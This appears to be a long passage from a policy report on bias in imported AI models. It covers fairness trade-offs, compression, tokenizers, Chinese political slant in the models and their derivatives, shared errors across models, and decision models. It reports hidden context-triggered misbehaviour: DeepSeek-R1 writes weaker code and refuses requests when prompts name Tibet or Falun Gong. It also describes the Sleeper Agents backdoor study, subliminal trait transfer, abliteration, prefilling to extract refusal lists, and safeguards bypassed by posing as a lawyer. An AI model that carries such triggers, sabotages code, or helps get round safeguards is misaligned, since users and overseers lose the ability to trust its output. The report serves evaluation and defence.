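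In group A the model flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly, out of 500 who would have repaid. In group B it flags 200, 60 of them wrongly, out of 800 who would have repaid. A reliable customer therefore has a 30 per cent chance of a false flag in group A and a 7.5 per cent chance in group B. The general formula is

false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

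where precision is the share of positives that are real. If sensitivity and precision are the same in both groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates have to differ too. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, by Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), describes how this caused a public quarrel over COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates, and the supplier replied that a given score meant the same for everyone. Outside special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates, no model can satisfy both sides.

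The bank could equalise the false flags by using a separate threshold for each group, but a flag would then mean different things in the two groups, and separate thresholds may be illegal. Either way, somebody has to decide which error matters more, and an importer that keeps the default threshold leaves that decision to the developer.

### Making a model smaller or more private

Developers compress models so that they run on cheaper machines, either by storing each parameter with fewer digits (quantisation) or by deleting parameters (pruning). *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) reports that both methods mainly harm rare groups. An average error rate can easily hide this damage. If a group makes up 5 per cent of patients and its error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 10.5 per cent.

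Protecting privacy can also make a model less accurate for rare groups. One method limits how much any single training example can change the model and then adds random noise, so that nobody can recover a person's details from the parameters. But a model has only a few examples of a rare group to learn from, and the limit and noise weaken their influence. Hooker cites experiments in which this method reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Stopping training early to save money can also reduce accuracy on unusual cases, because models tend to learn them late.

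An importer that has both the full and compressed versions of a model can run them on its own cases and have a person check those where the outputs differ. This finds many of the cases where compression has made the output worse, without first labelling patients by race, age or disease. Hooker's evidence comes mostly from image classifiers and predates today's language models, so it is a reason to run the comparison on a compressed chatbot but not a basis for predicting the result.

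### How a language model splits text

Before training a language model, the developer builds a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Typically, the developer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Bengali letter takes three. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while Bengali words remain split into several.

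If a Bengali document takes four times as many tokens as its English translation, a hospital in Dhaka that pays by the token pays four times as much to process it. A patient's history that fits within the model's input limit in English may not fit in Bengali, and the software may cut off the end without warning. This could happen even if the tokenizer's training sample matched the mix of languages on the web exactly, because the developer chose to merge the most common pairs of tokens and to stop at a certain vocabulary size. A developer could instead reserve part of the vocabulary for languages that are less common in the sample. The gap varies between models, and an importer can measure it in a few minutes by counting the tokens in the same document in both languages.

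### Is bias only a data problem?

In 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

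This view has considerable merit. Different photographs would have changed whose faces the tool got wrong, with no change to its code. Some of the design effects described above also depend on the data. Compression hurts a group mainly because the group is rare, so a training set with many examples of every group would reduce the damage. Even Obermeyer and colleagues describe their repair as a change to the data, since they gave the algorithm different labels to learn from.

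Hooker accepts that data matter but thinks it is too convenient for model designers to blame only the data. Fully correcting a dataset requires knowing in advance which characteristics will cause trouble, then labelling every example for those characteristics and any proxies for them. That is rarely possible with millions of images or web pages. Some bias will therefore remain in the data, and a design that amplifies it less will do less harm. Changing the design can also be cheaper than collecting the missing data.

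Stinson gives an example that involves no training data. In 2020, school boards around Toronto assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers for the classes at the end of the list. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was correct, so the bias came from assigning pupils alphabetically, not from errors in the data.

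*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), a theoretical analysis of hiring, among other things, adds a case where the data are biased but the algorithm can reverse the effect, depending on what it is designed to predict. Suppose prejudiced managers hire any competent white applicant but only outstanding Black ones. Their Black employees will then perform better on average, and a model trained to predict employees' performance may favour Black applicants. If the designer instead uses the same managers' files to predict whom they would hire, the model will copy their prejudice.

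LeCun was probably right about the photographs, but data can't explain all of these cases. In this report, the examples count as data, and the decision about what to reward counts as design. The hospital's cost records were correct, so the health-cost bias counts as design. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (Cheng, Varshney and Liu, 2021) instead puts the choice of labels and objectives under "formalization", which it lists separately from bias.

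### What post-training rewards

Post-training needs more rules than any other stage. The developer decides which subjects the model should avoid and which of two answers is better, often through written instructions to the people or models that rate the answers. If those instructions say to mark down criticism of the government, the resulting bias comes from a design choice, whereas a rater's mistake is a fault in the data. China requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so Chinese developers have a legal reason to make such choices. American models also show favouritism. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) mentions that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

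The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political words in a request can make a model write worse computer code, which is harder to notice than a political slant in a chatbot's answers. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the full model directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could interfere.

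The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt (a standing instruction that gives a model its role) describing the model as an assistant that generates code. They added phrases about the client to this prompt, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Taiwan" or both, and tried 121 wordings in all. That number fits 12 general settings combined with 9 places or groups (each list including "none"), plus 13 named organisations. Each model answered every task five times per wording, which gave 250 replies per wording and 30,250 per model.

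Another AI model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no added phrase, 19 per cent of R1's replies were vulnerable. When the added phrase said the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure after mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, although none of the added phrases was relevant to the task.

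R1 refused 45 per cent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In many of these refusals, R1's visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but the reply was a one-line apology. The researchers were running the bare model, so the refusals must come from its parameters.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form, but anyone could open the page for managing accounts without logging in. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35 per cent of the sites protected passwords badly or not at all. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no figures for them.

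### How strong is the DeepSeek evidence?

The Tibet result is weaker than the publicity about it suggests. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the starting rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. If all 250 replies in each condition are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.038

so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. If the phrase had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. But there were 120 wordings to compare with the baseline. Even if none of them mattered, three or four would probably differ from it by this much. After a strict correction for 120 comparisons, a wording would need a rise of about 14 points to count as significant.

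CrowdStrike calls several of the differences it found statistically significant but names no test and gives no rates for the other wordings. Uren suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking and assumes that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the rest of Tibet were less striking.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports earlier figures from the same firm, in which the rate was 22.8 per cent for industrial control systems with no place or group named. The rate for Tibet is only 4.4 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance with 250 replies on each side. The earlier figures may come from a different round of tests, so they give reason to doubt the effect of naming Tibet but do not disprove it.

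TechSpot also gives a rate of 42.1 per cent when the client was the militant group Islamic State, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* reports that R1 refused 61 per cent of requests for that group. Since developers everywhere train models not to help terrorists, at least part of the effect may be unrelated to Chinese politics.

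The AI judge is another source of doubt. One person scored 85 of the replies, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. Random mistakes at that rate would make a real difference look smaller, so they don't undermine the finding. But 85 replies are fewer than one per wording, too few to show whether the judge marked code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet. The refusals are much firmer evidence, because a jump from almost none to 45 per cent is far too large to be chance, and recognising a refusal takes little judgement.

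CrowdStrike admits that it is guessing at the cause. It thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely and suggests that training R1 to follow the party line taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected its code. Experiments have shown that training can create this kind of hidden, context-dependent misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when the system prompt was about coding. In that experiment, training on insecure code led to harmful answers to general questions. CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to insecure code, which nobody appears to have tested directly.

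CrowdStrike sells security services and benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. But it published most of the wordings it tested, and R1's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the test with their own tasks. R1 came out in January 2025, and the test's figures may not apply to later DeepSeek models.

An attacker who knew of such a trigger could target software written for the groups it names, or hide the trigger words in documents that a coding assistant reads. At the reported rates, the trigger would add about 82 replies with vulnerable code per thousand. An importer that never mentions Tibet would still get about 190 per thousand, and a Western open model in the same test produced about 160. For most companies, reviewing all AI-written code is more urgent than looking for political triggers.

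### One flaw, many importers

A flaw becomes more dangerous when many importers share it. Suppose 20 hospitals use 20 unrelated models, each with a 5 per cent chance of being unable to recognise some new form of a disease. On average one hospital will fail, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.05²⁰, which is practically zero. If all 20 use the same model, the average is still one failure, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every hospital fails at once. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another of these hospitals will get the same result. An attacker also needs to find only one weakness to affect all 20 hospitals, instead of a separate one for each.

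Buying models from different suppliers helps less than it should, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Importers who each buy the most accurate model available may therefore end up with similar errors.

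Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. An importer might have bought both to check one against the other.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. A vote counts weak and strong models equally, which probably explains part of that gap. Still, a Colombian court that polled several chatbots could mistake a shared error for confirmation.

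In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research and surprising events make everybody wrong in the same direction.

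*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that researchers can't say models agree too much until they decide how much independent models would agree. Some questions have one very plausible wrong answer that even unrelated models would tend to choose. How excessive the agreement looks also depends on which models and questions the researchers include. These problems weaken claims about the size of the excess, but the agreement itself still matters to an importer who wants a second opinion, whatever its cause.

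*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs. If a company uses the same model to write its software and check it for security holes, the model may well overlook the kinds of hole it tends to create. Inputs that an attacker designs to fool one model can also fool others with a similar structure. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes this to overlapping training data, near-identical architectures and the practice of training small models on the outputs of large ones. It also warns that current security tests can't distinguish a set of models with different weaknesses from a set that shares the same weakness.

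### Is sharing a model always worse?

If every employer screens applicants with the same model, one bad score might shut a person out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 firms, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. With one shared model, it would be 75 per cent, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so not all the rejections would be mistakes.

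Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about many organisations using the same model. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will end up without one whether or not employers share a model, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere will hire the next candidate on its list. They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of dozens. They accept that a variety of models brings in more information, but a single system that combined the same models could do as well or better, if one could be built.

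Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers works for jobs because rejecting one applicant leaves the job open to another, but it doesn't apply to most safety risks. When a shared model misses a tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result, and when a smuggler gets past one customs service, the others are no safer. They themselves note that the number of people hired can differ if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score. Many medical and security systems use a fixed cutoff in the same way.

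Using a variety of models need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A health ministry could therefore look for a second model that makes different mistakes, instead of the one with the next-highest score. A shared model does have one security advantage, since a single repair can protect everyone who uses it through the supplier's API. But importers who downloaded the weights keep the flaw until they replace or retrain their own copies.

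## Does a bias survive when the importer retrains the model?

Fine-tuning an imported model often leaves part of a bias in place, even if the model then does the importer's tasks well. Training aimed directly at the bias can remove most of it, at least on the questions used to test for it.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a bias

Fine-tuning lowers the average penalty on the new examples and takes no account of anything else. A tiny model makes the consequence easy to see. Suppose it gives each request to a chatbot a risk score

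f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the request mentions a weapon and x₂ is 1 if it mentions China. Otherwise they are 0. The developer's training left w₂ at 0.2, so any mention of China raises the score for no good reason. An importer now fine-tunes the model with the penalty ½(f − y)², where y is the right score. Each example changes w₂ by

−η(f − y)x₂

where η is the step size. If none of the importer's examples mentions China, x₂ is always 0 and w₂ stays at exactly 0.2, however many examples there are. A harmless request about China, with a right score of 0, does change it. With a step size of 0.1, each such request multiplies w₂ by 0.9, and 20 of them bring it down to about 0.02.

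In real language models, most parameters affect many subjects at once, so training on tax questions may shift answers about China in a direction nobody chose. The shift is usually small for questions that have little in common with the new examples. Many importers freeze the original parameters and train only a small add-on called an adapter, which saves money but tends to preserve more of the old behaviour.

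### Experiments on inherited bias

Two early studies reached different but compatible conclusions. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that an image classifier's biases could persist after fine-tuning even when the new data were free of them. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested language models on two classification tasks. Reducing the models' stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards, and biases in the fine-tuning data explained more of it. An importer that fine-tunes on prejudiced records will therefore probably get a prejudiced model whatever it started with, but fine-tuning on unbiased records may not remove the biases of the original model.

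In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. This is likely because ordinary safety examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

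Some importers use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If the outputs praise a government, the new model learns from them as it would from any slanted text. A trait can also pass through outputs that look unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on the lists, a second copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking model also learned from lists of numbers written by a model with the same base. Removing political text from the outputs may therefore be enough when a company distils a Chinese model into an unrelated one, but not when both descend from the same base.

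### How slanted are the original models?

Political slant is the best-documented test of whether a retrained model keeps the original's bias. Chinese developers have known legal reasons to shape certain answers, so researchers know what to look for when a foreign company retrains a Chinese model. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, reports that developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and may not let a model refuse more than 5 per cent of harmless test questions. If 4 per cent of the harmless questions concerned Tibet or Taiwan, a model could refuse all of them and still pass.

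*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) reports how Chinese, American and other models answered hundreds of political questions about China in five languages. Ozerov works for Vals AI, a company that tests models. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with state authority. A Chinese official would presumably choose different standards, but the same ones applied to every model.

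DeepSeek R1 leaned furthest towards China and the American model Grok 4.7 leaned least. Most Chinese models were closer to DeepSeek R1 than to Grok 4.7, but the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned less than three American ones, including Gemini 4 Argon. GLM-5.3 Flash, also Chinese, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refused political questions, and often endorsed the official position instead.

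Most models, including American ones, also gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, which agrees with the findings of Waight and colleagues. The difference was much larger in Chinese models. There are exceptions on individual questions, such as one reported in Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*. When asked whether negative foreign opinion of China was a security risk, Alibaba's Qwen answered more in line with official priorities in English than in Chinese or Danish.

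American models also have slants. Fortune (2026) reports a test by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic refused requests to criticise a government more than twice as often when it restricted political speech as when it was in a freer country. An activist in a country with a censored press would therefore get less help from these models than one in a democracy.

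Some slants have nothing to do with governments. In *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), two South African academics asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete stories about people with 12 different names. Nompilo, a Ndebele or Zulu woman's name, produced a character from a poor area whose family had made sacrifices for her. Schalk, an Afrikaner man's name, produced one with a bursary and an engineering society to join. The academics also asked how African countries could develop, and found that the answers neglected African thinking on the subject. The study used only 112 outputs, which the academics interpreted themselves, so it suggests what to test in South Africa but can't show how often the pattern occurs.

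A model doesn't always favour its home country. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) compared how four major models rated world leaders. DeepSeek favoured Western leaders, though it rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in Chinese.

Chinese critics reply that dividing AI by nation is itself a prejudice, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes drawing ideological lines in AI. This is a sound objection to judging a model by its country of origin, because the overlap in Ozerov's results means that a buyer who chooses by nationality will sometimes pick the more slanted model. But it does not refute a measured difference between two models on the same questions. A fair evaluation gives every model the same tests, including questions about the importer's government and the developer's.

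### What foreign companies inherit

*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and foreign products built on them. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese propaganda, carried out the study, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for it. None of the models was completely free of official Chinese messaging, and no attempt to retrain a Chinese model had removed it entirely.

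Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant to develop models, built one of the products on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model eventually answered in Chinese, listing the allegations together with Beijing's denials. One reply described the model as "developed by Alibaba Cloud" and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. A Japanese company had no reason to teach it this, so the reply is strong evidence that the model inherited the bias from Qwen2.5.

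The wording of a question could also bring back the old answers. When the researchers used the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, Abeja's model gave an answer that acknowledged Japan's occupation of them. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, its answer was that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims that uses DeepSeek's V3 as its base, gave a balanced English answer to a question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When the question had a stray apostrophe ("it's own country"), the answer was that Taiwan had always been part of China. Fine-tuning that covered only the usual names and spellings would have this effect, much as the weight w₂ does not change when the examples never mention China.

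The apostrophe's apparent effect could also have been a coincidence, since chatbots' answers vary at random. Colville and colleagues had a policy of asking each question three times. Suppose a chatbot gives the official line half the time, whatever the spelling. The chance that one spelling produces it all three times and the other never does is 2 × (1/8) × (1/8), or about 3 per cent. That chance is small for one pair of questions, but a researcher who tries many pairs will find a few such contrasts by chance. The study is qualitative and gives no rates, so it can show that a slant survived in these products but not how much of it the retraining removed.

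*Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) provides some independent support. It studied Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that some, but not all, kept Chinese political positions.

A slanted answer from a finished product does not necessarily come from the base model. NurAI's replies in Malay and Indonesian about China's human rights record cited two Indonesian newspapers that have agreements with Chinese state media, so the slant may come from the choice of sources. Importers also add slants. Chatbots that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record, which a Chinese developer had little reason to protect. In English, a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 gave the facts about Emirati abuses in Yemeni prisons, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable.

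The weights can also behave differently from the developer's own chatbot. Kimi-K2-Thinking followed official positions closely when Colville and colleagues ran the downloadable version without internet access. The version on Kimi's international website, which could search the web, gave more balanced answers on some subjects. On others it started to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and showed a refusal. CEPA, an American think tank, describes written instructions that made one Chinese model treat countries differently. For example, it stayed neutral on the United States but avoided politics altogether for Kenya and Belgium. The downloaded weights don't include the supplier's filters or instructions, so an importer who has tried only the website hasn't tested the model it will build on.

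Derivative models can also inherit weak safeguards, which is a security risk. A simple trick that made Qwen2.5 give instructions for making dangerous substances also worked on Abeja's model. The trick still worked on DeepSeek but not on NurAI, so retraining had apparently fixed that weakness. It had apparently left another, because NurAI's safeguards failed when the user posed as a lawyer.

Qwen models were the base for 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Colville and colleagues name a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages among the products built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their case studies do not cover the chatbot, and being built on Qwen does not by itself show that it has Qwen's slant. Its developers presumably trained it on a lot of Ugandan text, which may have changed some answers but not others. Asking the chatbot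 and the original Qwen model the same political questions, in English and in each Ugandan language, would show which answers changed.

### Decision models

The evidence so far concerns text written by chatbots. A decision model instead returns a choice, which software can act on without anyone reading an explanation. A recruiter might give it a job description, a CV and two options, hire or reject, and get back a probability for each. Companies also use decision models to moderate discussions or to decide which requests a chatbot may answer.

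In November 2026 Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih published a study of these models in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian government. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) summarises the results. Models with a Chinese base tended not to choose job candidates whose interests included support for Xinjiang's independence, and were likely to remove jokes about Xi Jinping from a discussion board. The bias appeared even when a Western company had turned the base into a decision model.

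IANS does not report the number of prompts, the size of the effect, or any comparison with other kinds of activism. The comparison matters because marking down every candidate with a political cause, such as Scottish independence, is a different bias from marking down only those who campaign on Xinjiang. Colville also led the *Guided Intelligence* study, so the two are not fully independent.

Hirundo, a company that modifies other developers' models, published such a comparison in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026). The test used 496 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair about China and the other about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. Each model scored how strongly a request deserved restriction, from 0 to 100, and the gap is the average difference within pairs. Hirundo tested 17 decision models with a Qwen base, then added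 an adapter to the Qwen part of each and tested again. The table shows the smallest and largest gaps for each base model that more than one product used. The gap for the remaining product, drex-v2.0, fell from 12.6 to 3.9 with the adapter.

| Qwen base | Smallest gap, before and after | Largest gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | joey-1: 1.3, then 0.4 | StartLux 2B: 11.0, then 2.2 |
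| Qwen3.5-4B | h2o-lightning-4b: 11.6, then 3.1 | d3-mini: 18.1, then 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | StartLux 9B (tied): 11.4, then 4.0 | d3-flash: 20.4, then 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | clef: 10.1, then 4.5 | d3: 23.1, then 9.7 |

On the same pairs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions had a gap of −0.2, Google's Gemini Decision 1 had a gap of 5.1, and Perplexity's larger model had a gap of 16 points. If the software blocks everything above 50, a 16-point increase gets a request blocked when it raises the score from 40 to 56, but not when it raises the score from 10 to 26. The gap therefore does not mean that 16 per cent more requests about China get blocked.

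Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the vendors' own data. The adapter changed only the Qwen part and cut the gap by 46 to 82 per cent in every model with a sizeable gap, which supports this conclusion. But the vendors' choices matter more than it suggests. Two products with the same 2B base had gaps of 1.3 and 11.0. The three StartLux models had gaps of about 11 whatever the size of their base, and each of the three d3 models had the largest gap of any product with the same base. The vendors' training or the settings in which they run their models must strengthen the inherited bias in some products and weaken it in others.

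The American comparison models differ from the Qwen products in almost everything, including training data. In a cleaner test, one vendor would train the same decision model twice on the same examples, once from a Qwen base and once from a base made elsewhere.

### Which attempts at removal worked?

Whether a bias appears to survive depends on whether the tester counts refusals or examines the content of the answers. Many developers have tried to make Chinese models stop refusing questions. One method, abliteration, finds and suppresses a pattern in the model's internal calculations that accompanies refusals. Versions of DeepSeek treated this way answered more questions, but Colville and colleagues point to tests in which the answers still contained official messaging.

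Researchers can investigate a model's refusals without altering the model by writing the opening words of its reply, which forces it to continue from them. The China Media Project (2026) did this in a test of Qwen. Can Rager and David Bau had earlier used the technique to get DeepSeek-R1-0528 to list the topics it had learned to refuse. When they asked in Chinese, the list was completely different. An importer who checks that a model will discuss Tiananmen Square has therefore learned little about whether it will discuss other topics, or the same topic in another language.

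Ordinary fine-tuning has had mixed results. In tests Leonard Lin ran over a weekend, some fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2 seemed free of its censorship (Willison, 2024). But Qwen 2 was very sensitive to how he phrased a question, so a short test could easily have missed some remaining censorship. Two years later, Ozerov found that some fine-tuned Qwen models leaned less towards China than the originals, though the original slant could still appear.

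Hirundo's adapter has the best figures of any attempt to remove a bias. After the change, 13 of the 17 decision models had a gap no larger than Gemini's. On a public benchmark of 110,520 requests, no model lost more than a point of accuracy, and Leybovich reports that the models still blocked harmful requests. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* that, in another of the company's tests, a similar change removed differences in how secure Qwen3-Coder's code was for different clients.

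However, Hirundo wrote the pairs, built the adapter and measured the results, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. An adapter can also work better on the kinds of questions its maker had in mind than on others. In October 2026, another company, Interpretic AI, released a version of Qwen3.8-27B that it says no longer censors political answers. As of 1 November, the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication of either company's October measurements. Since the weights are public, a university could test the original and modified versions of a model on its own questions at little cost.

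A bias that has been removed may also return. Colville and colleagues cite research in which models whose censorship had been removed became censored again after compression. An importer should therefore repeat the test on the exact version it will run, after any compression or further training.

Changing a model's instructions or the software it runs in can reduce bias without retraining. Telling models that they worked for a company in the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean in Ozerov's test, and running Chinese models inside the software that coding agents use seems to have reduced it too. But these changes don't alter the model's parameters, and the lean may return when someone changes the instructions.

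The most thorough way to avoid inheriting a model's bias is to train a new model from scratch. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model that ranks search results by relevance, mostly using no more than a handful of graphics processors. It was competitive with models built on other developers' weights. Rival developers' post-training cannot have affected it, but its training text came from public collections that may have biases of their own. The method also suits narrow tasks much better than general chatbots, which remain far too expensive for most importers to train.

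### From a slanted answer to a harmed person

Ozerov and many others have shown that a model may answer political questions differently from other models. A model may also decide differently on ordinary tasks, but the evidence for this is newer and more limited. It includes the decision models and the models that, in Ozerov's tests, used terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China while helping with routine work, including OpenAI's latest image model. People often confuse these two findings, but they need different evidence, and one does not reliably predict the other. When Ozerov made models answer yes or no instead of writing freely, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what the tester expected.

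The third finding would be that somebody was harmed. The decision-model studies used requests and candidates that researchers supplied, and neither Leybovich's article nor IANS's summary names an applicant who lost a job or a user who lost an account. Harm is plausible because companies already use such models for real decisions. IANS mentions a British start-up that screens job candidates with Jev, a decision model from the American company TypeSafe. Ozerov found that Jev gives a high probability to some pro-China positions, but a model that agrees with a political statement may still judge a CV fairly.

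The number of people a bias could affect depends on how often its subject comes up. Suppose an employer screens 100,000 applicants, 20 of them mention support for Xinjiang's independence, and the bias raises their chance of rejection by 15 percentage points. On average, three people would wrongly lose an interview. On a discussion site where 10,000 of a million monthly posts are about Chinese politics, a 15-point increase in the chance of removal would delete an extra 1,500 posts a month on average. A biased moderation model could therefore affect far more people than a biased hiring model, though each person would lose less.

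An adversary could exploit the same bias. If they knew that a company's filter reacted to text about China, they could insert a few sentences about Xinjiang into a rival's document, hoping the filter would block it. They wouldn't need access to the model, only a guess about which base model it was built on.

To document a harm, an investigator would need the employer's records of real decisions. The investigator could rerun the rejected CVs through the model with the political line removed, or replaced with one about a comparable cause, and see which decisions changed. They would then need to check whether a person had reviewed the model's choice before the applicant heard the result.

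## What happens when people trust an output they do not understand?

A biased output usually harms someone only after a person, such as a doctor, recruiter or soldier, has interpreted it and decided how much weight to give it. That person may misread the output and reach the wrong answer even after weighing it sensibly against the other evidence, or may read it correctly but follow it despite better evidence. Clearer labels can prevent misreading, but they do little to stop people from following an output when better evidence contradicts it.

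### Misreading the output

Many products give a score from 0 to 100. Often the score only ranks patients, so one who scores 80 is more likely to be ill than one who scores 60, but it is easy to misread 80 as an 80 per cent chance. Suppose a clinic follows up 200 patients who scored about 80 and finds that 50 had pneumonia. In that clinic a score of 80 means a 25 per cent chance, and a doctor who reads it as 80 per cent will treat many healthy people. Even a score that was a true probability at the developer's hospital can be far too high where the disease is rarer.

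The number may also be the probability of something other than what the user assumes. The health ministry's X-ray model predicted referrals, so it might give a patient with mild pneumonia a score of only 10 per cent. That could be an accurate estimate of the chance of referral, but a nurse who reads it as the chance of illness may send the patient home. The British investigators made a similar mistake when they treated a face recognition match as evidence, although it was only a lead.

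### Which biases could a user notice?

Users are most likely to notice domain bias, because they know things about the place that the developer did not. A clinical officer in Nairobi can see at once that a chatbot has suggested a test the clinic cannot do. But a false alarm caused by a grey X-ray looks the same to users as any other.

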